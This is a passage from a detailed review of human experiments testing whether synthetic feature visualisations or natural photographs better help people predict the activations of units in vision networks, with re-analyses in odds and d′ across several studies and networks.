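A single photograph helped participants more than a single synthetic image, which is hard to reconcile with the causal argument for synthetic images. An image that contained only the cause of the response should have its greatest advantage when participants see just one image, since someone with one photograph of a bird has no others with which to rule out the beak or the sky. Many publications present feature visualisations in a similar layout, with one strongly activating image per unit. Participants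 who saw one synthetic image were right less than two thirds of the time, even with query images from opposite ends of the range.

The layout with nine images of each kind repeated the conditions of Experiment I. The score hardly changed with natural references (92% to 91%) but fell from 82% to 72% with synthetic ones. Differences between participants would not normally produce a drop this large, because two standard errors on the difference is only about 6 percentage points.

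Some of the drop may come from the nine units picked for Experiment I because they looked interpretable, as Experiment II had no such units in its main trials. But even if participants had answered every synthetic trial with those nine units correctly, they would have averaged 77.5% on the other 36. The rest of the drop may come from the random choice of units or the different group of participants, and the two experiments can't separate these causes. The size of the benefit from synthetic images is therefore less certain than the finding that photographs help more. Across all four layouts of Experiment II, the probability of such a large advantage for photographs arising by chance was below 0.001.

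### The online replication

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were planning a new experiment with these workers and wanted to check that their data would be reliable. This was not an independent replication, because the team largely overlapped with that of the original study, but they tested far more people in a very different setting.

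Of the 260 participants, 130 saw only synthetic reference images and 130 saw only natural ones. In the laboratory, everyone had worked with both kinds, so experience with one could have affected how people read the other. Using separate groups ruled this out. The researchers used simulations to choose a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory.

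The online experiment used only units from the 3×3 branch, one for each of the nine modules. For each laboratory participant, 13 online participants saw the same trials. After an example and two practice trials, each online participant answered nine main trials mixed with three catch trials. This gave 1,170 main answers for each kind of reference, compared with 450 in Experiment I.

The researchers had less control over how carefully people worked at home, so they set rules for excluding data in advance. Participants had to answer at least two of the three catch trials correctly and could not choose the same position every time. They also had to spend at least 15 seconds on the instructions and between 90 and 600 seconds on the whole experiment. Most people met these conditions, and the researchers replaced those who did not.

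Participants scored 84 ± 3% with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones, so the advantage of natural references was not limited to a few people in one laboratory.

The online participants took about as long as the laboratory participants with natural references, but they were faster and seemed more confident with synthetic ones. The extra confidence had little basis, since they chose the wrong image in about a third of the synthetic trials. They may also have been faster because they made less effort with images that are hard to read, which could have widened the gap. If so, the laboratory score of 82% may be closer to what attentive people can do with synthetic images, and the online score of 65% closer to what people get from a quick look. The online participants also had much less practice, so the comparison can't show whether effort or practice mattered more.

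### Comparing the gaps on other scales

The advantage of photographs ranges from 9 to 19 percentage points in these results, but percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gaps at different levels of accuracy. A five-point rise removes a tenth of the errors when it starts from 50% correct, and half of them when it starts from 90%. Two other scales take this into account.

The odds are the number of correct answers for every wrong one. In Experiment I, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references, which gives odds of 82/18 ≈ 4.6, and 92% with natural references, which gives odds of 92/8 = 11.5. The odds of a correct answer were therefore about 2.5 times as high with natural references.

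The sensitivity measure d′ ("d prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes d′ as the strength of a signal relative to the noise. In the two-choice task, the signal is how much more the correct query image seems to resemble the strongly activating references than the other query image does.

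Suppose that each query image gives the participant an impression of resemblance, which varies from trial to trial. The impressions for correct and incorrect images both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for correct images is higher by d′. The participant chooses the image with the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variation of both images contributes to it. The participant is right whenever this difference is above 0, which gives

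P = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 · z(P)

Here P is the proportion correct, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. For P = 0.92, z(P) is about 1.41 and d′ is about 2.0. For P = 0.5, d′ is 0.

This formula assumes that participants do not favour one position on the screen. For the general case, Pallier, in *computing discriminability a d and bias with r*, uses

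d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

In this task, H would be how often a participant chooses a given position when the correct image is there, and F how often they choose it when the correct image is in the other position. If the participant has no preference for either position, F = 1 − H and the two formulas agree.

The odds and d′ values in this table are simple conversions of the published percentages and do not come from the studies themselves.

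| Experiment and references shown | Correct, natural | Correct, synthetic | Odds, natural | Odds, synthetic | Ratio of odds | d′, natural | d′, synthetic | Gap in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, nine of each kind | 92% | 82% | 11.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Experiment II, one strongly activating | 73% | 64% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Experiment II, nine of each kind | 91% | 72% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
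| Online replication | 84% | 65% | 5.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The gap in Experiment I (10 percentage points) is almost the same as the gap with a single image in Experiment II (9 points), but it is nearly twice as large in d′ because the 10 points lie closer to the top of the scale. Replacing one strongly activating image with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones raised d′ by about 1.0 for natural references but only by about 0.3 for synthetic ones. Participants did about as well with the full display of synthetic images as with a single natural one.

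The d′ values are rough. They assume equal standard deviations, which Stanislaw and Todorov note is doubtful for some tasks. They also come from percentages averaged over units of very different difficulty, and the d′ of an average score is not the average d′ of the units. In Experiment I, for example, all ten participants answered correctly for some units, and a perfect score corresponds to an infinite d′. But a higher percentage always converts to a higher d′, so the order of the conditions does not depend on these assumptions.

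Zimmermann and colleagues found that the advantage of photographs was 2.1 times as large online as in the laboratory when they measured it in accuracy, but only 1.35 times as large when they measured it in odds. Much of the apparent increase therefore came from measuring it in percentages.

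## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The two-choice task tests whether people can tell which photographs a unit responds to, but not whether they know what in a photograph causes the response. Suppose a unit responds to feathers and a participant wrongly thinks it responds to beaks. Given photographs of an owl and a saucepan, the participant still chooses the owl, because owls have both feathers and beaks. Natural exemplars can therefore produce high scores even if they leave people with the wrong idea of the cause. The main argument for synthetic images was that they separate causes from things that merely accompany them, and the two-choice task barely tests whether they do.

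Comments on the first study, including some from Chris Olah, prompted Zimmermann and colleagues to design a second task in 2021 to test this argument directly. They reasoned that people who understand a cause can predict the effect of an intervention. If a unit responds to feathers, covering a bird's feathers should lower the activation much more than covering its beak.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a similar test, called counterfactual simulation. A person sees an input, a model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the output to be different. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified this by asking people to choose between two changes. Nobody had used such a test for single units before.

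### One photograph, two patches

In each trial, the participant sees a photograph that activates the unit very strongly. Below it are two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part of the image. Nine strongly activating reference images appear on the left. The participant chooses the copy they think activates the unit more strongly and rates their confidence from 1 to 3, as in the first task.

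The patch measures 90 × 90 pixels, which is 40% of the image's width and height, so it hides about 16% of the picture. Its colour is the average of the pixels it covers. A computer tries every possible position and keeps the two that leave the activation highest and lowest. The copy with the higher activation is the correct answer.

The instructions explained the task with a photograph of a dog and a swan in water. The example unit, from mixed5a, had synthetic images that show bird-like shapes. A patch covered the swan in one copy of the photograph and the dog in the other, so the correct answer was the copy that still showed the swan. The researchers placed these patches by hand to make the example easy, and most real trials were harder.

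Because both copies come from the same photograph, recognising the general kind of scene doesn't help. The natural references also rarely had the same ImageNet label as the query photograph, so participants could not simply look for the labelled object. A square grey or brown patch might have disrupted the network's processing of the whole image. To check, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely labels for each image with and without the patch, and found an overlap for 97.8% of images. This check is loose because it concerns the network's final output and not the unit, but it suggests that the patches did not cause a general failure.

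### Five kinds of reference

The experiment had five conditions, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers who saw only that kind of reference:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualisations made with the 2017 method.
- **Natural:** nine strongly activating photographs.
- **Mixed:** five such photographs and four synthetic images.
- **Blurred:** the nine photographs from the natural condition, with everything blurred except one square the size of the patch. The computer placed this square where it gave the highest activation.
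- **None:** no reference images.

Researchers often look at both kinds of image together, as in the mixed condition. This condition might have combined the precision claimed for synthetic images with the familiarity of photographs. The blurred condition is roughly the reverse of the query, because it shows participants which part of each reference photograph matters most to the unit.

The 18 units were the ones randomly chosen from the 3×3 and pooling branches in Experiment I. Each participant answered 18 main trials and three catch trials, which gave 900 main answers per condition. All five conditions used the same ten sets of query photographs, so no condition had easier ones. Five people in each condition saw each set.

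Zimmermann and colleagues excluded data by much the same rules as in the online replication of the first task, with somewhat different time limits. They also excluded participants who did not answer a whole block of four practice trials correctly within five attempts. This rule did not apply to the group without references, since practice trials without references have no obvious answer. Participants received feedback only during practice, whereas in the laboratory they had received it after every trial.

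### Nearly equal scores

All four kinds of reference image helped by about the same small amount. The table gives the scores of the online participants and of the study's two first authors, who took the test in every condition.

| References | Online participants, correct | Two first authors, correct | Online participants, time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
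| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

In their abstract, Zimmermann and colleagues report 68% for synthetic images, a one-point discrepancy that does not affect the conclusions. Among the online participants, only the condition without references differed significantly from the others.

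Participants predicted no better with mixed references than with either kind alone, so there is no sign that the two kinds of image give people different information they can combine. However, participants in the mixed condition saw only about half as many images of each kind. A fairer test of whether synthetic images add information would show people the same nine photographs with and without extra synthetic images.

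In the online version of the first task, participants scored 84% with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones. In the occlusion task, the score with synthetic references was about the same as before, but photographs no longer had an advantage. This could be because much of their earlier advantage came from context, such as the branches and sky around a bird, which helps people identify a similar photograph but not the part that activates the unit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the occlusion task had no weakly activating references, which had particularly helped people who saw photographs in the first task. Even if context does explain the change, synthetic images were no more helpful than photographs in the occlusion task.

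The first authors, who had designed the task and certainly tried hard, scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness or misunderstanding can't explain most of the online participants' low scores. But the authors' scores don't reflect expertise alone, because they saw the same query photographs repeatedly. They first labelled the main object in each photograph, then answered without references, and then completed the conditions with references. The four-point difference between their scores with natural and synthetic references is within the margin of error.

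Even the seven-point benefit of reference images may be a slight overestimate. Only the online participants who saw references had to pass the practice block, which removed some people who did not understand the task and gave the rest more training. When the authors did the task themselves, they showed a similar benefit, but they always did the condition without references first, when they were least familiar with the photographs.

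### Rules that need no references

Participants without references still scored 60%, well above chance. In the first task, people without references had scored close to 50%. The patches themselves must therefore have given something away, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple rules that people might have used:

- Choosing the copy whose patch was further from the centre gave 49%, no better than guessing.
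- Choosing the copy in which more of the main object was visible gave 63%. Three of the researchers judged by eye what the main object was.
- Choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied region, such as plain blue sky, also gave 63%. The measure of variety was the standard deviation of the covered pixels.
- Choosing the copy whose patch covered the region that people were less likely to look at gave 61%. This rule used DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in an image.

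Someone who knew nothing about the unit but followed the second or third rule would have scored within four points of the people who studied synthetic images.

The main-object rule may be right more than 63% of the time. That figure is the average for three judges scored separately, but Zimmermann and colleagues also report that a majority vote among the three was right 70 ± 2% of the time. In 58 of the 180 query photographs, the judges could not settle on a main object, and the analysis used random choices. If these choices were right half the time, the vote was right for about 80% of the other 122 photographs. For most photographs with a clear main object, then, a person could find the right answer without knowing anything about the unit.

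This happens because the computer puts the patch where it lowers the unit's activation least, which is often on the background. The problem was worse in a later pilot study with 42 people, reported in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). Participants without references scored 83% with patches placed this way. That study used units from the output layer, each of which represents a class of object, so the main object was an even better clue.

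### Agreement between participants

Two groups can have the same average score and still make quite different choices. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore measured how often pairs of people gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the proportion of trials on which two people agree, and c is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. For example, suppose two people agree on 12 of 18 trials and would agree on 9 by chance. Then p = 0.67, c = 0.5 and κ = 0.33.

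That is also the highest average kappa between participants, for pairs who both saw natural references. It was 0.29 for pairs with mixed references, 0.28 for pairs with no references and 0.24 for pairs with blurred ones. Pairs who saw synthetic references agreed with each other less than pairs who saw none, with a kappa of 0.14. Excluding comparisons of a rule with itself, the highest value in the analysis was 0.40, between participants with natural references and the rule based on DeepGaze IIE.

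Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that people draw more consistent information from photographs because they are used to looking at them. Whatever the reason, the low agreement among people shown synthetic images is a problem for the claim that these images convey precise information. If nine of them made the cause of a unit's activation clear, people who saw them should make the same predictions, but they agreed less than people in any other condition. But high agreement doesn't show understanding. People shown natural references may have agreed partly because they kept the same eye-catching regions visible, as their match with the DeepGaze rule suggests.

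### Larger differences in activation

Some trials were harder because the two patches had similar effects. Zimmermann and colleagues measured the difference as

D = (A_high − A_low)/A_photo

where A_high and A_low are the unit's activations for the two copies and A_photo is its activation for the uncovered photograph. If the photograph of the dog and the swan gave an activation of 10, and covering the dog reduced it to 9 but covering the swan reduced it to 4, D would be 0.5.

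D varied widely, even though every query photograph activated its unit very strongly. Accuracy tended to rise with D. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.5 for units in the pooling branch and much weaker for those in the 3×3 branch.

At least part of the trend probably arises because D is large when one patch covers a conspicuous object and the other covers background, which makes the trial easier for everyone. In the pooling branch, the correlation was about 0.43 even for people without references, who had no information about the unit. The trend therefore can't be due only to people understanding the units but failing to see small differences.

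### How much the result counts against the causal claim

Participants who saw synthetic images did no better than those who saw photographs, although they should have if synthetic images isolated causes in a way that people could use. Two standard errors on the difference between the conditions is about 5 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for synthetic images but not a small one. Performance was also nearly equal for most individual units, so the overall result does not seem to come from averaging units where synthetic images were much better with units where they were much worse.

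*Mechanistic Interpretability*, a summary of the research group's work from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that feature visualisation conveyed no more information than "simple baselines" in the two experiments. This is accurate if the baselines are photographs. Synthetic images do convey some information, however, since people did better with them than without reference images in both tasks.

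A more serious problem is that no condition showed that knowing what causes a unit to activate improves performance on this task. The blurred references came closest to testing this. They marked the most important region in nine photographs, yet participants scored only 66%. Participants may not have worked out what the nine regions had in common, or they may have worked it out but found it didn't help them choose between the patches. The task is possible, because participants had to get all four trials in a practice block right, but the researchers had picked those trials as the easiest they could find. Participants scored 60% with no references and 67% in the best online condition, which left little room for one kind of reference image to do better than another.

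The size of the patch may be part of the reason. One motivation for the study was the question of whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face. In a photograph of a whole dog, a patch that covers 40% of the image's width will often hide both. A participant who believes the unit responds to eyes and one who believes it responds to faces will then choose the same copy, and both will be right. Only a close-up, in which the patch can cover the eye and leave most of the face visible, would distinguish between the two beliefs. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the picture, covering any one part makes little difference. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed size and shape limits how precisely a patch can cover the responsible part. In a later test without patches, described in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people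 to click on the place in a new image where a feature was active, but they showed synthetic and natural images together and so did not compare them.

The choice of photographs also limits the result. In the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, whatever activates it is likely to be prominent and easy to mistake for the main subject. With photographs that activate the unit less strongly, predicting the effect of a patch might depend more on knowing what the unit responds to and less on spotting the subject.

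People also learn little from strongly activating images about what lowers a unit's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, showed that units can respond to the absence of something. For instance, a network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks another breed's snout. An image synthesised to maximise the activation also lacks that snout, so viewers cannot learn from it that the snout matters. Hesse and colleagues recommend also synthesising images that minimise the activation. The first task had included such images among its weakly activating references, but the occlusion task left them out. The omission probably affected few answers, because photographs that activate a unit very strongly should contain little that suppresses it. But it meant that the task tested only whether people knew what causes a unit's activation to rise.

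## Other networks and less extreme test images

The 2020 and 2021 experiments all used units from one network, built in 2014, and query images from the far ends of each unit's activation range. In their 2023 study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the two-choice task on nine networks, then repeated it on two of them with query images that activated the units less extremely.

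There were two reasons to think newer networks might be easier to understand than InceptionV1. Networks trained on more images make decisions that agree better with people's, perhaps because they rely on more of the features that people use. Larger networks also have more units, so a single unit may not have to respond to several unrelated things.

### The experiment

The researchers tested 84 units from each network. They first picked a layer at random and then a unit within that layer, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. They skipped the first layers, where people can inspect the filters directly.

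Each participant on Mechanical Turk worked with one network and one kind of reference image, in the layout with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. They completed 40 main trials and five catch trials, with feedback after each. For every combination of network and reference type, 63 people passed the quality checks, giving 2,520 answers, or 30 per unit.

These numbers came from a pilot study in which the first authors and their colleagues judged units from InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet-50. The two networks differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a 10-point difference would matter in practice, and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect it reliably. If scores vary between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 84 units has a standard error of about 15/√84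 ≈ 1.6 points. Two networks would then have to differ by nearly 5 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. A single unit's score is much less certain, because its standard error can reach 9 points with 30 answers.

The researchers collected 133,310 answers about 767 units, including those from the later tests with harder query images. They kept 76,000 answers, from just over 1,900 people, and rejected 57,310. Of the rejected answers, 10,570 failed only because the person had already taken part. The rest make up about a third of all answers, so the scores describe only people who paid attention and had solved the practice trials.

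The researchers released the answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI, 2023). It contains the choice, confidence rating and response time for each answer, along with the query and reference images. The first version, from July 2023, had just over 120,000 answers, and the researchers later added more. They wanted others to use the data to develop automatic measures of how well people can understand a unit. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

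### What each comparison isolates

The nine networks differ in size, architecture and training. The table lists the comparisons that Zimmermann and colleagues planned, along with other differences that could affect the result.

| Question | Networks compared | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the number of weights matter? | InceptionV1 (6.8 million) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | Architecture and training method |
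| Do width and depth matter? | InceptionV1, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 | How the layers are connected |
| Does the type of building block matter? | ConvNeXt-B (convolutions), ViT-B (transformer) | The kinds of layer sampled |
| Does the amount of training data matter? | ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50, ViT-B and Clip ViT-B | What the network learns to do |
| Does adversarial training matter? | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 | Very little |

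Some of these comparisons isolate the effect of size better than others. WideResNet-50 is essentially ResNet-50 with more feature maps inside its blocks, so comparing the two mainly tests width. InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt-B are eight years apart and have little in common except that both use convolutions. If one of them had been much easier to understand, the experiment could not have shown whether size was the reason.

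The comparison of training data has a similar problem, because the networks also differ in their training task. The ordinary networks learned from about one million labelled ImageNet photographs, whereas the Clip versions learned to match images with their captions, using 400 million images from a collection called LAION. A difference between ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50 could therefore come from the larger dataset or from the captions.

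### Similar scores in all nine networks

With natural references, participants scored about 80% for all nine networks, according to the project page by Zimmermann and colleagues. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network did better than InceptionV1, while ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers did worse. In the researchers' plots, the average scores for both kinds of reference lie roughly between 60% and 90%.

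Synthetic references gave lower scores than natural ones in all seven networks on which the researchers tested them, which did not include the two transformers. The advantage of natural references was therefore not specific to InceptionV1. The researchers had also tuned the synthetic images for each unit, so settings designed for another network are unlikely to fully explain the lower scores.

The networks classified about 60% to 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand with natural references. With synthetic references, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose, though this trend rests on only seven networks. The two that did best with synthetic images were InceptionV1, the oldest, and Robust ResNet-50, whose adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Both had a particular advantage, since researchers developed the visualisation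 method on InceptionV1, and adversarial training should make synthetic images clearer. The trend may therefore have little to do with accuracy.

A sample of 84 units could miss small differences between networks, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the networks are equally easy to understand. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the IMI data to check the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), an automatic substitute for human participants that estimates from image similarity how often people would choose correctly. The average MIS for each network in IMI correlated at 0.98 with the human average. They then used the MIS with natural references to score all units outside the first and last layers of 835 networks.

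The average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, but the correlation was about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between networks. The comparison also does not show that higher accuracy causes lower scores. By this measure, newer networks had not become easier to understand. They may have become slightly harder to understand, but nine networks are too few to establish this.

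In 2026, Colin and colleagues questioned whether raw scores from different networks are comparable, because people can answer by elimination. They repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50% if the score measured only their understanding of what activates it. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

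In the original study, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Strongly activating photographs therefore added about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. Both differences are about 3 points, too small to show that either network is easier to understand. The control experiment is more useful for interpreting scores of around 80%. For ResNet-50, people who had seen only what the unit does not respond to still achieved about a third of the original score above chance.

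### Synthetic images from an adversarially trained network

Most networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with imperceptible changes that cause a wrong answer. Gradient ascent can exploit the same weakness, because a faint pattern that means nothing to a person may raise a unit's activation faster than a recognisable shape. The random shifts and rotations in the 2017 method counter such patterns but don't change the network.

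Adversarial training changes the network. At each training step, a program searches for the small change to a photograph that increases the network's error the most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed photograph. In symbols, the training looks for

the weights w that minimise the average of max L(w, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, L is the network's error and ε is the largest change allowed. Fewer faint patterns can alter the answer of a network trained this way, so gradient ascent should have to draw something larger and more visible to raise an activation substantially. The training protects the network's final answer, not its individual units, so clearer visualisations are a likely but not guaranteed side effect. Engstrom and colleagues in 2019 and Wong and colleagues in 2021 had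 both reported that adversarial training improved visualisations.

In the two-choice task, participants who saw synthetic images scored substantially and significantly higher for Robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary ResNet-50. Their scores for the robust network were also significantly higher than for every other network except InceptionV1. But Zimmermann and colleagues still found natural references "far more helpful".

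Patterns that exploit the network's weaknesses probably explain part of the synthetic images' disadvantage, since a network with fewer such weaknesses gave more useful images. They can't explain all of it, because photographs kept a clear advantage in the robust network. Adversarial training also changes what the units respond to, so some of the improvement could come from units responding to things that are simpler to draw.

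The improvement is also of limited use for understanding an ordinary network. Robust ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 have different units, so a clear picture of a unit in one does not explain a unit in the other. The improvement helps only people who can choose how to train their network and who accept the lower accuracy that robust training usually brings.

### Query images from nearer the middle

Borowski and colleagues warned in 2020 that their results might not hold for less extreme query images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50. They still took the references from the far ends of each unit's activation range, but took the two query images from closer to the middle.

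A photograph at the 99th percentile activates a unit more strongly than 99% of photographs. The table shows how far each level of difficulty is from the extreme, given that ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs. The last column gives the difference in activation between the two query images for a unit whose activations follow a normal distribution. It assumes that the weakly activating query is as many percentiles from the bottom as the strongly activating query is from the top. The ranks and differences are illustrative calculations and do not come from the study.

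| Difficulty | Strongly activating query | Approximate rank | Difference between queries, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the top 180 | 200 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 | 2.1 |

Even the medium level requires only a fairly coarse judgement, because one photograph is near the top 1% for the unit and the other is near the bottom 1%. In this example, the difference between their activations is still about two thirds of the difference in the easy task. Real activations may have longer tails than a normal distribution, in which case that fraction would be smaller.

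Accuracy with natural references nevertheless fell sharply at the medium level in both networks, and fell further at the hard and very hard levels. With synthetic references it fell almost to chance. According to the study's text, this happened at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test synthetic images at the hard level. However, the published plot by Zimmermann and colleagues shows synthetic results for ResNet-50 only, and labels the more difficult condition "Hard", their name for the 95th percentile. Either the text or the label must be wrong. If the label is right, accuracy fell almost to chance at the 95th percentile, and synthetic images may still be of some use at the 99th.

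Almost every unit became harder to predict as the query images became less extreme, but some became much harder than others. Two units for which people chose correctly 95% of the time with extreme photographs could have very different scores with more ordinary ones. A unit's score with extreme photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand its behaviour in general.

By an oversight, the researchers kept only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment the same at every level. Accuracy still declined rapidly for those 63 alone, so the change of units does not explain the decline.

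### Whether the harder task is fair

The harder task might be unfair if a unit responds to different things at different levels of activation. For a unit that responds very strongly to feathers and moderately to wire mesh, all nine strongly activating references might show birds while the query image at the 95th percentile shows a fence. A participant could understand the references perfectly and still have no way of knowing that the fence is the right answer.

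Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that such a unit's activation distribution should have more than one peak, with a large peak around the middle for most photographs and a small, separate peak at the top for photographs with feathers. They plotted the distributions of 15 randomly chosen units, and each had a single peak and declined smoothly towards both ends. They concluded that units probably show the same kind of behaviour on the query images in the harder task as on those in the easy one.

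This reply is weaker than it looks, partly because the 15 units came from InceptionV1, whereas the harder task used ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50. A single peak also doesn't show that a unit responds to only one kind of content. Two equally large groups of photographs, each with normally distributed activations and a standard deviation of 1, produce a single peak whenever their averages are no more than 2 apart. Rare content is even easier to miss. If one photograph in a thousand contains wire mesh, those photographs won't form a visible peak of their own. The plots make it unlikely that these units have a large, clearly separate second mode, but they can't rule out a mixture of features.

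If the unit responds only to feathers, people did not learn to recognise its weaker responses to them. If it also responds to mesh, the references left that out. In both cases, a person who has studied the unit's most extreme images is poorly prepared for a photograph that activates it more strongly than 99% of others. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy. If content is missing, the references need to cover more of the activation range, which is easy with photographs and hard with optimisation. If participants fail to recognise weaker instances of the same content, they might need more practice, or pictures that show which part of the photograph matters.

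The high scores in the earlier experiments therefore apply to a narrow set of photographs. For the roughly 98% of photographs between the 1st and 99th percentiles, the 2023 results give much less reason to trust people's predictions, especially those based on synthetic images, which hardly helped in the one test that used less extreme photographs.

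## Differences between layers and between feature maps

The nine networks had similar average scores, but scores varied considerably between units within each network. People predicted some units perfectly and did little better than guessing on others. In the human data, a unit's depth in its network explains little of this variation, partly because each layer's score is based on so few units.

### Early and late layers

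Synthetic images did not work better for the early layers of InceptionV1, which respond to simpler patterns, although Borowski and colleagues had expected them to. In Experiment I, scores were fairly high throughout the network with both kinds of reference. Only the first and last of the nine modules, mixed3a and mixed5b, seemed slightly harder. Participants scored higher with natural references in most modules and most branches.

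The score for each module is an average over only five units, with ten answers per unit for each kind of reference. Units vary a lot, so five give a poor estimate of a whole module. If their scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as in the pilot for the nine-network study, the average has a standard error of about 15/√5 ≈ 7 points. Two modules would then have to differ by almost 20 points for the difference to be distinguishable from sampling noise, so the slight dips at mixed3a and mixed5b could easily be due to chance.

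Experiment II covered only five modules but tested 16 units in each. Participants gave 368 answers per module for each kind of reference, though across all four layouts, including the difficult one with a single reference image. The pattern was much the same. The advantage of photographs across most of InceptionV1 is therefore better supported than any ranking of its layers.

In their nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a layer's position and its average score with natural references. A positive correlation means that later layers tend to be easier to predict. Most networks showed no substantial correlation. The exceptions were Clip ResNet-50 and Clip ViT-B, the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, whose later layers were clearly easier to predict than their early ones. The correlations were much smaller for the same architectures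 trained on ImageNet.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that training on very large datasets might make later layers easier to understand and early layers harder. Learning from captions could have the same effect, because captions mostly name things that people have words for.

The lack of correlation in the other networks is weak evidence that depth does not matter. ResNet-50, for example, has about 50 convolutional layers and about as many normalisation layers, which rescale activations. The researchers sampled units from both types and from the outputs of the network's larger blocks. With 84 units spread over more than 100 layers, most layers contributed one unit or none. A rank correlation also detects only a steady rise or fall, so it would miss a curve that falls and then rises.

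### Easy and hard feature maps

Borowski and colleagues also looked at each of the 45 feature maps in Experiment I separately. For the easiest maps, all ten participants chose correctly with both kinds of reference. These maps seemed to respond to clear parts of objects or to simple shapes. For instance, their strongly and weakly activating images contrasted dogs with humans, food with cats, or round things with angular ones. Some of the maps that eight or more participants got right with both kinds of reference also had an obvious colour or texture.

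The researchers identified several features of the harder maps:

- The reference images were too varied for a viewer to see what they had in common.
- What they had in common did not match any familiar concept.
- The decisive detail was very small, such as an eye.
- The cues conflicted, because a query image resembled both sets of references.

The images for one unit from the pooling branch of mixed4a had both small details and conflicting cues. In one participant's trial, the strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, and the weakly activating ones contained eyes and limb-like shapes. The correct query image showed a frog, which has eyes, earthy colours and limbs. Even so, eight of the ten participants answered correctly for this unit with synthetic references and nine with natural ones.

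Another surprising case is the mixed3a unit whose photographs show clear stripes but whose synthetic images show apparently random lines. Eight people answered correctly with the photographs and seven with the synthetic images. A pattern that looks clear to a researcher who already suspects the answer may be much less clear to a participant. The list of difficulties has a similar weakness, because the researchers drew it up after they had seen the scores.

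Two feature maps were hard with one kind of reference image but not the other. For a unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For a unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed5b, nine were right with synthetic images and four with photographs. In both cases, Borowski and colleagues thought the images in the harder condition were too diverse. They also found it difficult to identify any concept in the synthetic images for the mixed4d unit.

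The mixed5b unit suggests that synthetic images may sometimes be the better choice, but there were only ten answers per condition. If the kind of reference made no difference to a unit and 13 of its 20 answers were correct, a split at least as uneven as nine correct answers in one condition and four in the other would still happen by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers also picked these two maps out of 45 because they were extreme.

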